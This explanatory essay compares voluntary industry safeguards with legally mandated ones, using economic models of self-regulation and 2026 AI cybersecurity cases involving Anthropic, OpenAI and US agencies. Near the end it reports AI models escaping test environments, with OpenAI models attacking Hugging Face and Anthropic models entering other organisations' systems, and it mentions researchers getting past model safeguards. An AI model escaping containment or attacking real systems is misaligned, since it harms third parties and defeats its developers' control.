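# Defensive measures as an alternative to regulation: how industry self-regulation and mandated safeguards compare

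## What do "self-regulation", "mandated safeguards" and "defensive measures" mean?

Industry self-regulation is the practice of companies setting rules for themselves, individually or through a trade body, that no law requires them to follow. A mandated safeguard is a protective measure that the law requires, with a penalty for leaving it out. Governments have chosen between the two, or mixed them, in industries from chemicals to nuclear power, and they now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). In the AI debate, a defensive measure is one that protects possible victims whatever AI model an attacker uses, such as patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Defensive measures and regulation are often not alternatives, as a case from 2026 makes fairly clear. But companies that would bear the cost of a new law sometimes offer help with defences in its place, and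 both sides can then start to treat the two as alternatives.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, but not the general public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme, the company and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. An attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws and use them to break in.

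Finding flaws turned out to be much faster than fixing them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers often maintain these projects. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Timing explains some of that gap, since many of the reports were recent and industry convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up.

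Several groups could reduce the danger. Anthropic can limit who uses the model and block dangerous requests. Software companies can search their own products for flaws, as Mozilla did when it fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Maintainers can write patches, though a patch protects nobody until the hospital or bank running the software installs it. Those organisations can also take precautions that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. A government can order any of these groups to act or leave the decision to them.

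A developer safeguard is a measure that a company applies to an AI model or within its own organization, as Anthropic does with its own model. It covers only that company's models, and Anthropic expected many other companies to build equally capable ones soon. A patch works against all of these models but closes only one flaw in one program, while a block on the model protects every possible target at once, including those who never update anything. Together, defensive measures build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Anthropic planned to build as much resilience as possible during the defenders' window, the period when defenders have a new capability before it becomes widely available to attackers.

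### Who decides, and where the protection sits

This debate mixes two questions. The first is whether a protective measure is chosen by industry (a firm or an industry body) or required by law. The second is whether the measure is applied at the developer or at the possible victim, which here includes the people who write and maintain the victim's software. Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second, so there are four combinations, and there was an example of each in 2026.

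| | Protection at the developer | Protection with the possible victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A firm or industry body decides** | Anthropic blocks high-risk hacking requests in its public model | Mozilla fixes 271 flaws in Firefox |
| **The law decides** | US export controls force Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026 | US federal agencies must fix their most dangerous flaws in as little as three days |

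The top-left cell is what most people mean by AI companies regulating themselves. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public, and small automated filters stop it from doing things like writing code that exploits a flaw. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser limits, and organisations must apply for access. Anthropic chose these restrictions itself. Promises to a government also belong in this cell if no law backs them, as with the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026.

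An industry body can also take the firm's place in self-regulation. After the events of June, described below, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. This is still self-regulation, because any of the companies could withdraw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the scale, Anthropic said it hoped the scale would become a basis for rules across the industry, and called for strong regulation to write those rules into law. In this way, a measure can start as self-regulation and later become a mandated safeguard.

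The export controls in the bottom-left cell are a blunt example of the law acting on a developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with a new filter that catches the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic maintained that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. The order shows that a government can impose a developer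 safeguard at short notice without a purpose-built law, though AI statutes are a more deliberate way of doing so.

The debate often overlooks the bottom-right cell. One example is the binding directive on patching that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US cyber defence agency, issued to civilian federal agencies on 10 June. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that CISA issued it partly because hackers now use AI. Agencies must assess each flaw by whether the system faces the internet, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. In the worst cases, they have three days to fix the system, disable it or take it offline. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to *AI directive focuses patching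 efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (Federal News Network, 2026). At one agency that CISA examined, about 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Patching is a clear example of a defensive measure, and here it is compulsory. The directive binds only federal agencies, as CyberScoop pointed out, so it is an order from one part of government to others. Private firms can face such duties too. A 2005 statute exposed US electric utilities, which could be victims of an attack on the grid, to penalties if they neglect the required protections.

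The directive also followed from an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies*, the order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The policy therefore made the defensive measure mandatory and the developer safeguard optional, the reverse of how people usually pair the terms. A company that offers defensive measures instead of regulation is making two proposals, one about where protections should be applied and one about whether they should be mandatory, and it's possible to accept the first and reject the second.

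### External costs, free riding and regulatory capture

The usual argument for insisting on safeguards starts from external costs, meaning harm that falls on people outside the firm that causes it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) gives the standard example of a factory that pollutes a river. The pollution damages fisheries downstream, but the factory pays nothing for the damage and so has no financial reason to stop. An AI developer is in a similar position if a criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital. Unlike the factory, the developer would also suffer, through lost customers or a government order like the one in June. But its loss could be far smaller than the hospital's, and a company that weighs only its own loss will spend too little on prevention.

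Possible victims can also create external costs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, gives the electricity grid as an example. Utilities share power when demand is high, so one that neglects its security can endanger the supply of all the others. The study also notes that over 89 million people in the US live or work less than two miles from a high-risk chemical site. The owner of such a site is a possible victim of sabotage, but the neighbours could suffer more. Leaving defence to possible victims works well only where they bear most of the cost of their own carelessness, so the economic case for compulsion applies in both columns of the table.

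Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without showing the same restraint. In Lenox's account, it undermines voluntary schemes because firms in an industry share a reputation. Outsiders find it hard to tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge the industry as a whole, and when some firms pay to improve its reputation, the others benefit too. A firm can stay out of the scheme, or join and do little. Its rivals have few ways to punish it, since competition law forbids them to boycott it together and it can always leave the scheme. Mitch and colleagues see the same pressure among AI developers, who may hold back on security if they believe their competitors are doing so. A legal duty on every firm removes that particular worry. Free riding also affects defensive measures, since many companies run open-source software and each gains from a patch regardless of who paid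 for it.

These are arguments for rules, and regulatory capture is one of the main arguments against relying on them. The term describes a regulator or a rule coming to serve the industry that it is meant to restrain; PolicyEd's *Reforming Regulation* has a similar definition, in terms of industries that come to dominate their regulators. No bribery is necessary. A company whose profits depend on a rule will pay people to follow every draft of it, while each member of the public has too small a stake to bother. The result may be a rule with no teeth. It may also be a very demanding rule that large firms can afford and small ones can't, which then protects the large firms from competition. Mitch and colleagues raise the second possibility for AI, warning that overly strict security standards could keep smaller developers out of the market. (A rule can burden small firms without anyone having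 captured it, so the burden alone proves little.)

Regulatory capture is a better argument against badly designed regulation than for self-regulation, because under self-regulation the industry writes the rules from the start. A voluntary code, though, lacks the state's power to shut out competitors.

### Four elements of a working scheme

The RAND study offers a way to judge whether a scheme will work, which depends on more than who decides and where the protection sits. Mitch and colleagues compared US regimes that make organisations protect sensitive data or dangerous facilities. They count seven, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, defence contractors' computer systems, health records and payment cards. They also draw on an eighth, for cloud services that federal agencies use. They picked cases that differed in who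 was in charge, what needed protecting and whether participation was voluntary. They examined each regime's origin, governance and means of getting firms to comply, and, where they could, how well it had worked. They also used published research and 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

All the regimes had four elements to some degree, and where one of the four was weak, compliance tended to be patchier.

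Institutional capacity is the authority, money and expertise to run the scheme. The US health department enforces privacy rules on more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30%, falling to 60 investigators at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

The requirements are what organisations have to do. A regulator can prescribe the method (build a fence) or the outcome (keep intruders away from the chemicals). Prescribed methods are easier to check, but they don't suit every site. For example, fencing an open university campus makes little sense if only one laboratory is sensitive. Prescribed outcomes let organisations use their own judgement, but this means they can also do too little. Both industry and government have fallen short in writing requirements. Federal auditors found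 that the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised best practice, and that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

Verification means checking that organisations meet the requirements, and the evidence against taking a firm's word for this is strong. The Defense Department originally let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found some without basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login. The department has since required independent assessments of many contractors. Outside checks can also be poor. Researchers tested the scanning tools behind payment-card certification and found that some missed known flaws, so businesses sometimes got certificates despite serious weaknesses.

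Enforcement gives organisations a reason to care about the result of the check. It can be a fine, the loss of a licence or contract, or public exposure. Regulators in these cases usually asked for a plan to fix the problem and seldom used their harshest penalties, but the threat of those penalties has to exist. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical-plant rules expire in 2023, and CISA has been unable to enforce them since. Enforcement can also come from outside the state. The payment-card industry, for example, writes and enforces its own standard.

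The four elements can help a comparison identify schemes that are likely to fail, but having all four doesn't guarantee that a scheme will prevent harm. This is because Mitch and colleagues could observe compliance much better than security, as little public data exists on how secure the organisations really were. They drew no firm conclusion about which regime protects best, and went on to use the four elements in designing possible regimes for AI.

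It gives mixed results when applied to the software-flaw case. Anthropic has the capacity to restrict its own models, and it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before it launched Fable 5. It also had some outside verification, since the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR were among those who tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release. But the company writes the requirements and can revise them. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version. Help Net Security relays Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before, but the company's own scheme includes no penalty if they are not.

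CISA's patching directive has strong authority and precise requirements, but agencies may lack the capacity to comply. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of flaws that hackers are known to exploit, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Federal News Network that he doubted whether more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

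## Why would a company offer safeguards to head off a law?

Companies do offer voluntary safeguards, often when a law looks likely, even though free riding should make them rare. In 1995 six of the biggest Wall Street securities firms tightened their controls on derivatives sales, which the *Wall Street Journal* described as an effort to head off legal restrictions. A technical director at the US trade association for home appliances said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes both examples and works out when the tactic succeeds and who gains from it.

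Heading off a law means acting voluntarily so that legislators drop or weaken a rule. (Economists call this preemption, but in US law that word usually refers to a federal law overriding state laws.) The tactic can work because campaigning for a law is expensive. If a company already gives the public most of what the law would, the rest may not be worth the cost of a campaign.

### Making a campaign not worth the cost

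Maxwell and colleagues model pollution control in three stages. Firms first decide how much, if at all, to cut their pollution voluntarily. In the second stage, the public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the balance of spending determines how much further the law makes firms cut. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods at a cost that depends on the total amount of pollution control, voluntary and compulsory.

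People have to learn how the pollution affects them, find out which remedies would work and agree on a strategy before they can lobby. The cost of organising in this way is central to the model, which sets it at zero for firms because they are few and know their own costs.

Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth $100 million, and organising and lobbying for it would cost $30 million, leaving the public $70 million better off. If the firms voluntarily provide protection worth $70 million, a campaign could win at most another $30 million and would still cost $30 million, so the public has no reason to start one. The firms avoid the most demanding part of the law and the cost of fighting it.

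In general, the tactic needs two conditions to hold. Write V for the level of voluntary protection and f for the organising cost:

- The public stays out if its welfare with V alone is at least as high as its welfare from campaigning on top of V, minus f.
- The firms make the offer if their profit with V and no campaign is at least as high as their profit after a campaign against an industry that had done nothing.

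How much firms offer therefore depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If it is hard enough, no campaign will come and firms do nothing. As organising gets easier, firms have to offer more. If it becomes very easy, satisfying the public may cost firms more than fighting over a law, and in that case they stop offering anything. So helping campaigners can increase self-regulation up to a point and then end it.

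Firms gain when the tactic works, since otherwise they wouldn't try it. The public arguably gains too, because voluntary cuts improve its position even if it campaigns. A law would then add less protection, but the difference would be smaller than the voluntary cuts, so total protection would be higher than if the firms had done nothing before the campaign. The public would also spend less on lobbying. In the illustration, a campaign that starts from the firms' offer might leave the public $75 million ahead instead of $70 million, and the firms would have to match the higher figure to prevent a campaign. If the public still chooses not to campaign, it must be better off than if the firms had done nothing and it had fought for a law.

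This result requires that lobbying by one side not change the effectiveness of the other side's lobbying too much. It also requires that firms be unable to reverse their voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues give the example of a firm that builds a cleaner process into its production technology. The model therefore fits a factory that has already installed new equipment much better than a company that has published a policy it can revise next year.

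The gain is also measured against a political fight that, in the model, is likely to produce poor results. Consumers far outnumber firms, so free riding weakens the public's side more, and the resulting law is weaker than the one that would be best for everyone. Self-regulation can end up even further from that ideal. The model therefore shows only that self-regulation can leave the public better off than a costly campaign for a weak law, not that it is good policy.

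Firms face a free-rider problem too, since each would prefer the others to make the cuts that keep the public from campaigning for a law. Some voluntary restraint survives because a firm may realise that its own contribution decides whether a campaign starts, but firms acting separately can head off a law in fewer situations than firms acting together. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let an industry coordinate on such restraint. They also warn that subsidising consumer groups could backfire by making firms give up on self-regulation. I think this warning is only as strong as the assumption that the restraint is irreversible.

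### Toxic releases and conservation groups

In the model, firms cut pollution more where the threat of a law is greater. To test this prediction, Maxwell and colleagues used data on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40% over that period, although no law limited these chemicals. For each state and year, they divided releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries responsible for most of the releases.

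The study measured the threat mainly by the number of members per head of population in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members care about pollution and already belong to an organisation, so they can campaign more easily. Pollution might also affect membership, because people who dislike it may move to cleaner states. The study therefore compared releases with the membership predicted from factors such as education and voting. States with more predicted members had lower releases per dollar of goods. The relationship was highly statistically significant, and it held after accounting for income, population, land and water area, and the general downward trend.

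This supports the model, but other explanations fit too. States with many graduates and few Republican voters may have had newer factories, or customers who cared more about pollution. The comparison can't really separate the fear of a law from these influences.

A federal law also played a large part in this apparently voluntary clean-up. A 1986 statute required manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures in June 1989. In the model, publication makes it easier for the public to organise and so increases the pressure on firms. Over the six years, the dirtier states moved closer to the cleaner ones, with Montana as the only exception. But Maxwell and colleagues also cite evidence that reporting firms' shares fell on the day the figures came out, and that the firms whose shares fell furthest later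 cut their releases more than others in their industry. Whether those firms feared regulation or were simply embarrassed in front of their investors, they were responding to a disclosure required by law.

In 1991 the EPA added a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals, with no penalty for missing the targets. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other reported chemicals. The paper suggests that firms took the programme as a warning of future federal rules, but acknowledges that the programme's effect is hard to measure.

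### Bargaining over a law that may never pass

In the first model, firms act and the public reacts. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) instead models negotiation between a firm and a regulator who both know that the legislature might step in if they fail to agree. With a single firm, the paper finds that there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature. A more likely law generally leads to a stronger agreement. With several firms, free riding can prevent any agreement.

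A made-up example shows why a deal is possible. Suppose that protection at level a costs the firm a², so each extra unit costs more than the last. A proposed law would require a = 10, at a cost of 100, and has a 40% chance of passing. If the firm waits, its expected cost is 40, so it should accept any deal that costs less than that, meaning any level of protection below √40, or about 6.3. If the public waits, it can expect protection of 4 on average (a 40% chance of 10). Any deal between 4 and 6.3 is therefore better for both sides than waiting.

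| Chance that the law passes | Protection the public can expect by waiting | Most protection the firm will accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 6.3 |
| 70% | 7 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

If the chance of a law falls to 10%, the possible deals lie between 1 and about 3.2. The firm's best offer has halved, although the danger to the public is the same. A regulator without a credible threat of a law can still get a deal, but only a weak one.

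A deal can be much better for society than waiting for a law that may not pass. Suppose each unit of protection is worth 20 to the public. A deal at level 5 brings benefits of 100 and costs the firm 25, a net gain to society of 75. Waiting for the law has a 40% chance of bringing benefits of 200 at a cost of 100, so the expected net gain is only 40. If the law were certain to pass, the net gain would be 100, and the public would have no reason to settle for less. Whether the deal is better than regulation therefore depends a lot on whether it is compared with an enacted law or with a bill that will probably fail.

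The example relies on two assumptions that aren't always true. The first is that early units of protection cost the firm less than later ones. If every unit cost the same, the most protection the firm would accept would equal what the public could expect by waiting, and there would be nothing to bargain over except the cost of the political fight. The second is that half the protection is half as valuable. This is reasonable for many kinds of pollution, but not where safety depends on the weakest point. If an attacker needs only one open flaw to get into a hospital's computers, fixing half of the flaws may protect almost nobody, and a small chance of fixing them all could be worth more than a guarantee of fixing half.

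Economists disagree about how often such deals are good for society. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* describes a model in which industry and green groups lobby over whether the law passes. In that model, a deal that improves welfare always emerges and is more efficient than the law. But Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, finds that deals could reduce social welfare and even raise the industry's own costs.

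### What happens to the deal when the threat fades

Nothing in the example so far makes the firm keep its side of the bargain. Suppose the two sides agree on protection of 5 when the law has a 40% chance of passing. The firm pays 25 and avoids an expected cost of 40. A year later, legislators have moved on, and the chance of a law has fallen to 10%. Having no deal now has an expected cost of 10, so the firm would save 15 by abandoning its promise.

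The company might still keep its promise if breaking it would revive the bill. With these numbers, the threat of a revived bill is enough only if it raises the chance of a law back to at least 25%. A contract with a penalty above 15 would also give the company enough reason to keep its promise, though the measure would then no longer be voluntary in the ordinary sense.

The deal itself can weaken the threat of a law. Thomas Lyon, who co-wrote the first model, explains in the magazine *Regulation* (2003) that an industry acting together can persuade politicians and the public that it has solved the most urgent problems and that their effort would be better spent elsewhere. Lyon gives the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as an example. Lyon doesn't expect the public to suffer, because dissatisfied activists can still campaign and will have saved their resources for it.

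That answer is fair if activists can tell that the industry has broken its word and can quickly rebuild support for a bill. It is weaker if the news coverage that made the first bill possible has gone. Self-regulation may also be slow, even where firms keep their promises. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper on boycotts and self-regulation, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

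Governments can also weaken the threat of a law. Lyon describes how the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993, dropped it by June after fierce opposition, and then turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes. An industry that expects a subsidised voluntary programme if a bill fails has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to restrain itself in the meantime.

### Do modest programmes reduce support for a law?

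In both models, the public, or the regulator acting for it, carefully judges what firms offer. If people instead settle for much less than they should, firms can head off a law with weak safeguards, and the public may be worse off. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how people respond to such offers through experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials in the US.

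The activists came from two sources. In late 2013, 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, completed a survey. The researchers also emailed 10,710 people who had signed an online petition on climate change, and 1,722 clicked through. In addition to the activists, they surveyed a sample of the US public and two samples of officials.

The questions covered six environmental issues, among them bluefin tuna, wind turbines and genetically modified food. On plastic packaging, for example, respondents read a short argument for and against a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, and gave their opinion. They then imagined that all manufacturers had voluntarily agreed to use a minimum share of recycled plastic, and answered again. In another scenario, only half of the manufacturers had agreed. The minimum share was 70% for some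 respondents, which would be a huge change from industry practice, and 30% for others.

Even modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the strict law. In simulations based on the experiments, Malhotra (2019) found that supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary programme, 16% when the whole industry adopted a weak one, and 4% when it adopted a demanding one. The weak programme therefore had about four-fifths of the effect of the demanding one. The level of participation mattered more than what the programme required, and the effects were strongest when every company joined.

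The weak pledges could fall well short of the proposed law. On fuel efficiency, the law would have required at least 60 miles per gallon from every new car, and the weak pledge was for 40. Malhotra and colleagues chose 40 because it was similar to the existing federal standard, although the pledge would have applied to each car and the standard applied to an average.

These results undermine the first model's more reassuring conclusion, that firms have to offer the public something as valuable as what a campaign would win. Respondents in the experiments seem to have judged the offer largely by how many companies had signed up, so an industry could get most of the political benefit from a cheap programme if every company joined. The results also suggest that a pledge by one or two firms, however generous, may do little to stop a law.

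But the percentages may not hold in real campaigns or for milder laws. They come from simulated political contests, whereas real legislators also hear from lobbyists and party leaders. The respondents imagined a programme that the companies would carry out, and nobody told them it was inadequate, as the industry's opponents would in a real campaign. The laws were also drastic, and mostly outright bans. Someone who would drop a ban on plastic packaging in return for more recycling might still want a milder law, such as a duty to report or a minimum standard. Outside an experiment, a company's announcement could even increase support for a law by convincing some people that the problem is serious enough to need one.

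### When restraint brings a stricter rule

Voluntary safeguards can also work against a company by revealing something about its costs. If one firm shows it can meet a demanding standard and stay in business, regulators may decide that others can too.

Lyon's example is the chemical company DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and aerosols. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 1999, because CFCs damage the ozone layer. New evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, and DuPont volunteered to stop producing CFCs by 1999. By June 1990 governments had tightened the agreement to require a full phase-out by 2000, and many observers partly credited DuPont's decision.

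DuPont had good reason to welcome the stricter rule. Its CFC patents had expired decades earlier and CFCs made little profit, while DuPont was well ahead of its competitors in developing alternatives. The rule moved customers to a market where DuPont had the advantage. Lyon notes that a voluntary phase-out is a more convincing signal than lobbying that a rule would be affordable, because the company has to spend money on it instead of just making the claim.

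So it matters who makes the offer. According to Lyon, an industry acting together usually wants to avoid a rule, while a single firm acting ahead of its rivals may want one. The aluminium company Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, then testified in favour of compulsory climate legislation and asked that it give credit for past cuts. A firm that wants no rule has a reason to hold back, since doing more than necessary could show regulators how much they can demand. This may be why an industry programme often settles on something every member can already do, though the experiments suggest the simpler reason that a weak programme is often enough.

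### Restraint for other reasons

Companies adopt some voluntary safeguards for reasons other than heading off a law. The motives are often hard to tell apart from outside, but when a bill dies, a company that was responding to it can be expected to cut back its safeguards, and one with other reasons to keep them.

One reason is pressure from customers. Stephen Maurer, in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, points to private initiatives that helped reduce dolphin deaths worldwide by 97%. He argues that private standards work when a few big customers insist on them and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins, so they can't afford to lose the business. Big retailers worry about shoppers switching brands. This pressure doesn't depend on a threatened law, but buyers must care about the harm and be able to see which suppliers cause it. Malhotra is more sceptical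 about ordinary shoppers, citing evidence that they respond to prices and don't care much about corporate responsibility.

Existing law can also encourage restraint. A firm that expects to pay damages when its product hurts someone has a reason to make the product safer, whether or not a new bill is pending. This incentive is weaker if victims can't prove who caused the harm, or if the damage would exceed what the firm could pay.

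Some measures save money. The Natural Resources Defense Council and Dow Chemical found changes to Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan, that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The council then invited 65 other firms to try similar projects, but none agreed. Lyon accepts that savings and environmentally minded customers explain some corporate restraint, but thinks their role is modest compared with the chance to influence regulation.

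## Are AI companies proposing defensive measures in place of regulation?

One prominent AI investor has clearly proposed defensive measures in place of regulation. The leading AI companies mostly haven't, at least since September 2026, when OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in addition to the defensive help it was already offering. However, OpenAI's president helped to fund a campaign network that wants light rules. Some of the strongest supporters of putting defence first work for governments or think tanks, not for companies that sell AI models.

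### Andreessen's case against new laws

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs AI companies. In a 2023 essay on the firm's website, he considers five risks that people commonly attribute to AI. He dismisses four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

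Andreessen would respond to criminal uses of AI partly by enforcing existing law, since hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes. "We don't even need new laws", he writes, though he would allow a new ban if someone found a harmful use that was still legal. He would also use AI to prevent these crimes, through cyber defence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. To counter fake videos, for example, people could cryptographically sign real content so that viewers can check where it came from. He expects the world to be much safer if effort shifts from trying to ban AI to using it for defence.

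Andreessen openly proposes defensive measures in place of regulation, but his argument works much better against a ban than against regulation in general. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, so suppressing it would take a world government watching every computer. A rule requiring a few large companies to test their models or report accidents would not need such a government.

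Existing criminal law also leaves a gap, because it punishes attackers but does not require developers to prevent attacks. In the summer of 2026, hackers linked to Iran attacked water utilities in at least 12 US states, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and American prosecutors will probably struggle to bring them to trial. Defence and regulation compete for effort only if they need the same people or money, and the engineers who patch software and the legislators who write bills are mostly different people.

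### What OpenAI offered in 2026

OpenAI's defensive offers are harder to classify because they hardly mention regulation. Its action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published on 29 April 2026, aims to get capable models to trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. OpenAI checks who is applying and gives approved users models that refuse fewer hacking tasks, with stricter vetting and monitoring for the more dangerous capabilities. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities would get help through security companies and other intermediaries. OpenAI argues that advanced hacking abilities will almost certainly spread worldwide, so the US and its allies should use their temporary lead to strengthen their defences.

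The plan argues mainly against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners, which is roughly what Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos Preview that month. It also includes developer safeguards, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft and cutting off users who abuse it. But OpenAI would set and enforce all of these safeguards itself, while the government would share intelligence and coordinate.

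A year earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI had come closer to proposing a trade. It suggested regulatory relief in exchange for working with the US government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). But cooperating with the government is not the same as protecting possible victims.

The offers became more urgent after an accident in mid-July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI code. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's post about the incident ended by inviting defenders to apply for access to its models. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the incident to show off its models, but Fortune found no evidence of this. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that by late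 July the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of the model involved. OpenAI was therefore promoting its models as a defence while also needing officials to be comfortable with their release.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the fullest argument for acting quickly in *The Defender's Window*. Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in a real attack, and warns that companies were releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with hacking abilities only a few months behind the best. The essay lists ten steps for defenders, such as having an AI agent search their code for flaws, then write and test the fixes. In one small example, ChatGPT found 13 weaknesses in Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. The essay doesn't discuss regulation, but its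 point about open-weight models is still serious, because a rule that binds only OpenAI wouldn't stop an attacker from using someone else's model.

On 27 August, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face among the signatories. The letter asks every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses, and asks governments to widen access to defensive AI and pay for cyber defence at essential services that can't afford it. It also says frontier AI companies should provide model access, training and "significant funding", though The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that it names no sum. The letter proposes no legal duty for AI developers, but it doesn't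 ask governments to hold back from regulating either.

A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access to the company's own security models and products, with training and technical help. It aimed for defenders to use the full amount within six months. The programme gives priority to water and electricity utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. These organisations often have the oldest systems and the smallest security teams, so the help could matter a lot. But providing $1 billion worth of its own products may cost OpenAI much less than that, and some of the users may become paying customers when the subsidy ends.

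Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, had raised this issue when the letter came out. In Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions*, Sehgal points out that the companies asking governments to fund defensive AI would also be paid to supply it, which "doesn't make the warning wrong, but the recommended response isn't neutral". Sehgal would judge the response by whether hospitals and water utilities get money to spend on what they need or subsidised access to particular products. OpenAI's billion is subsidised access, and a utility whose main problem is 20-year-old equipment might prefer the money.

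### The charge of hypocrisy, and OpenAI's reply

The consumer group Public Citizen responded to the letter the same day with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. The group's director of federal AI policy, JB Branch, accused the industry of releasing powerful systems, fighting regulation "tooth and nail" and then asking for help with the dangers it had helped create. In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, Branch argued that if the threat justifies urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight for the companies. On this view, the industry's plan would enrich Silicon Valley without protecting the public from how the industry develops AI.

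Branch's conclusion doesn't follow for every threat. If the main danger is a criminal with a foreign open-weight model, paying for a hospital's defences could make sense even if rules for American labs would achieve little. But Branch's argument is strong for the accidents that preceded the letter. OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later discovered that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real targets. In these cases the developer had failed to contain its models, and a duty to contain them or report escapes would apply directly to that failure.

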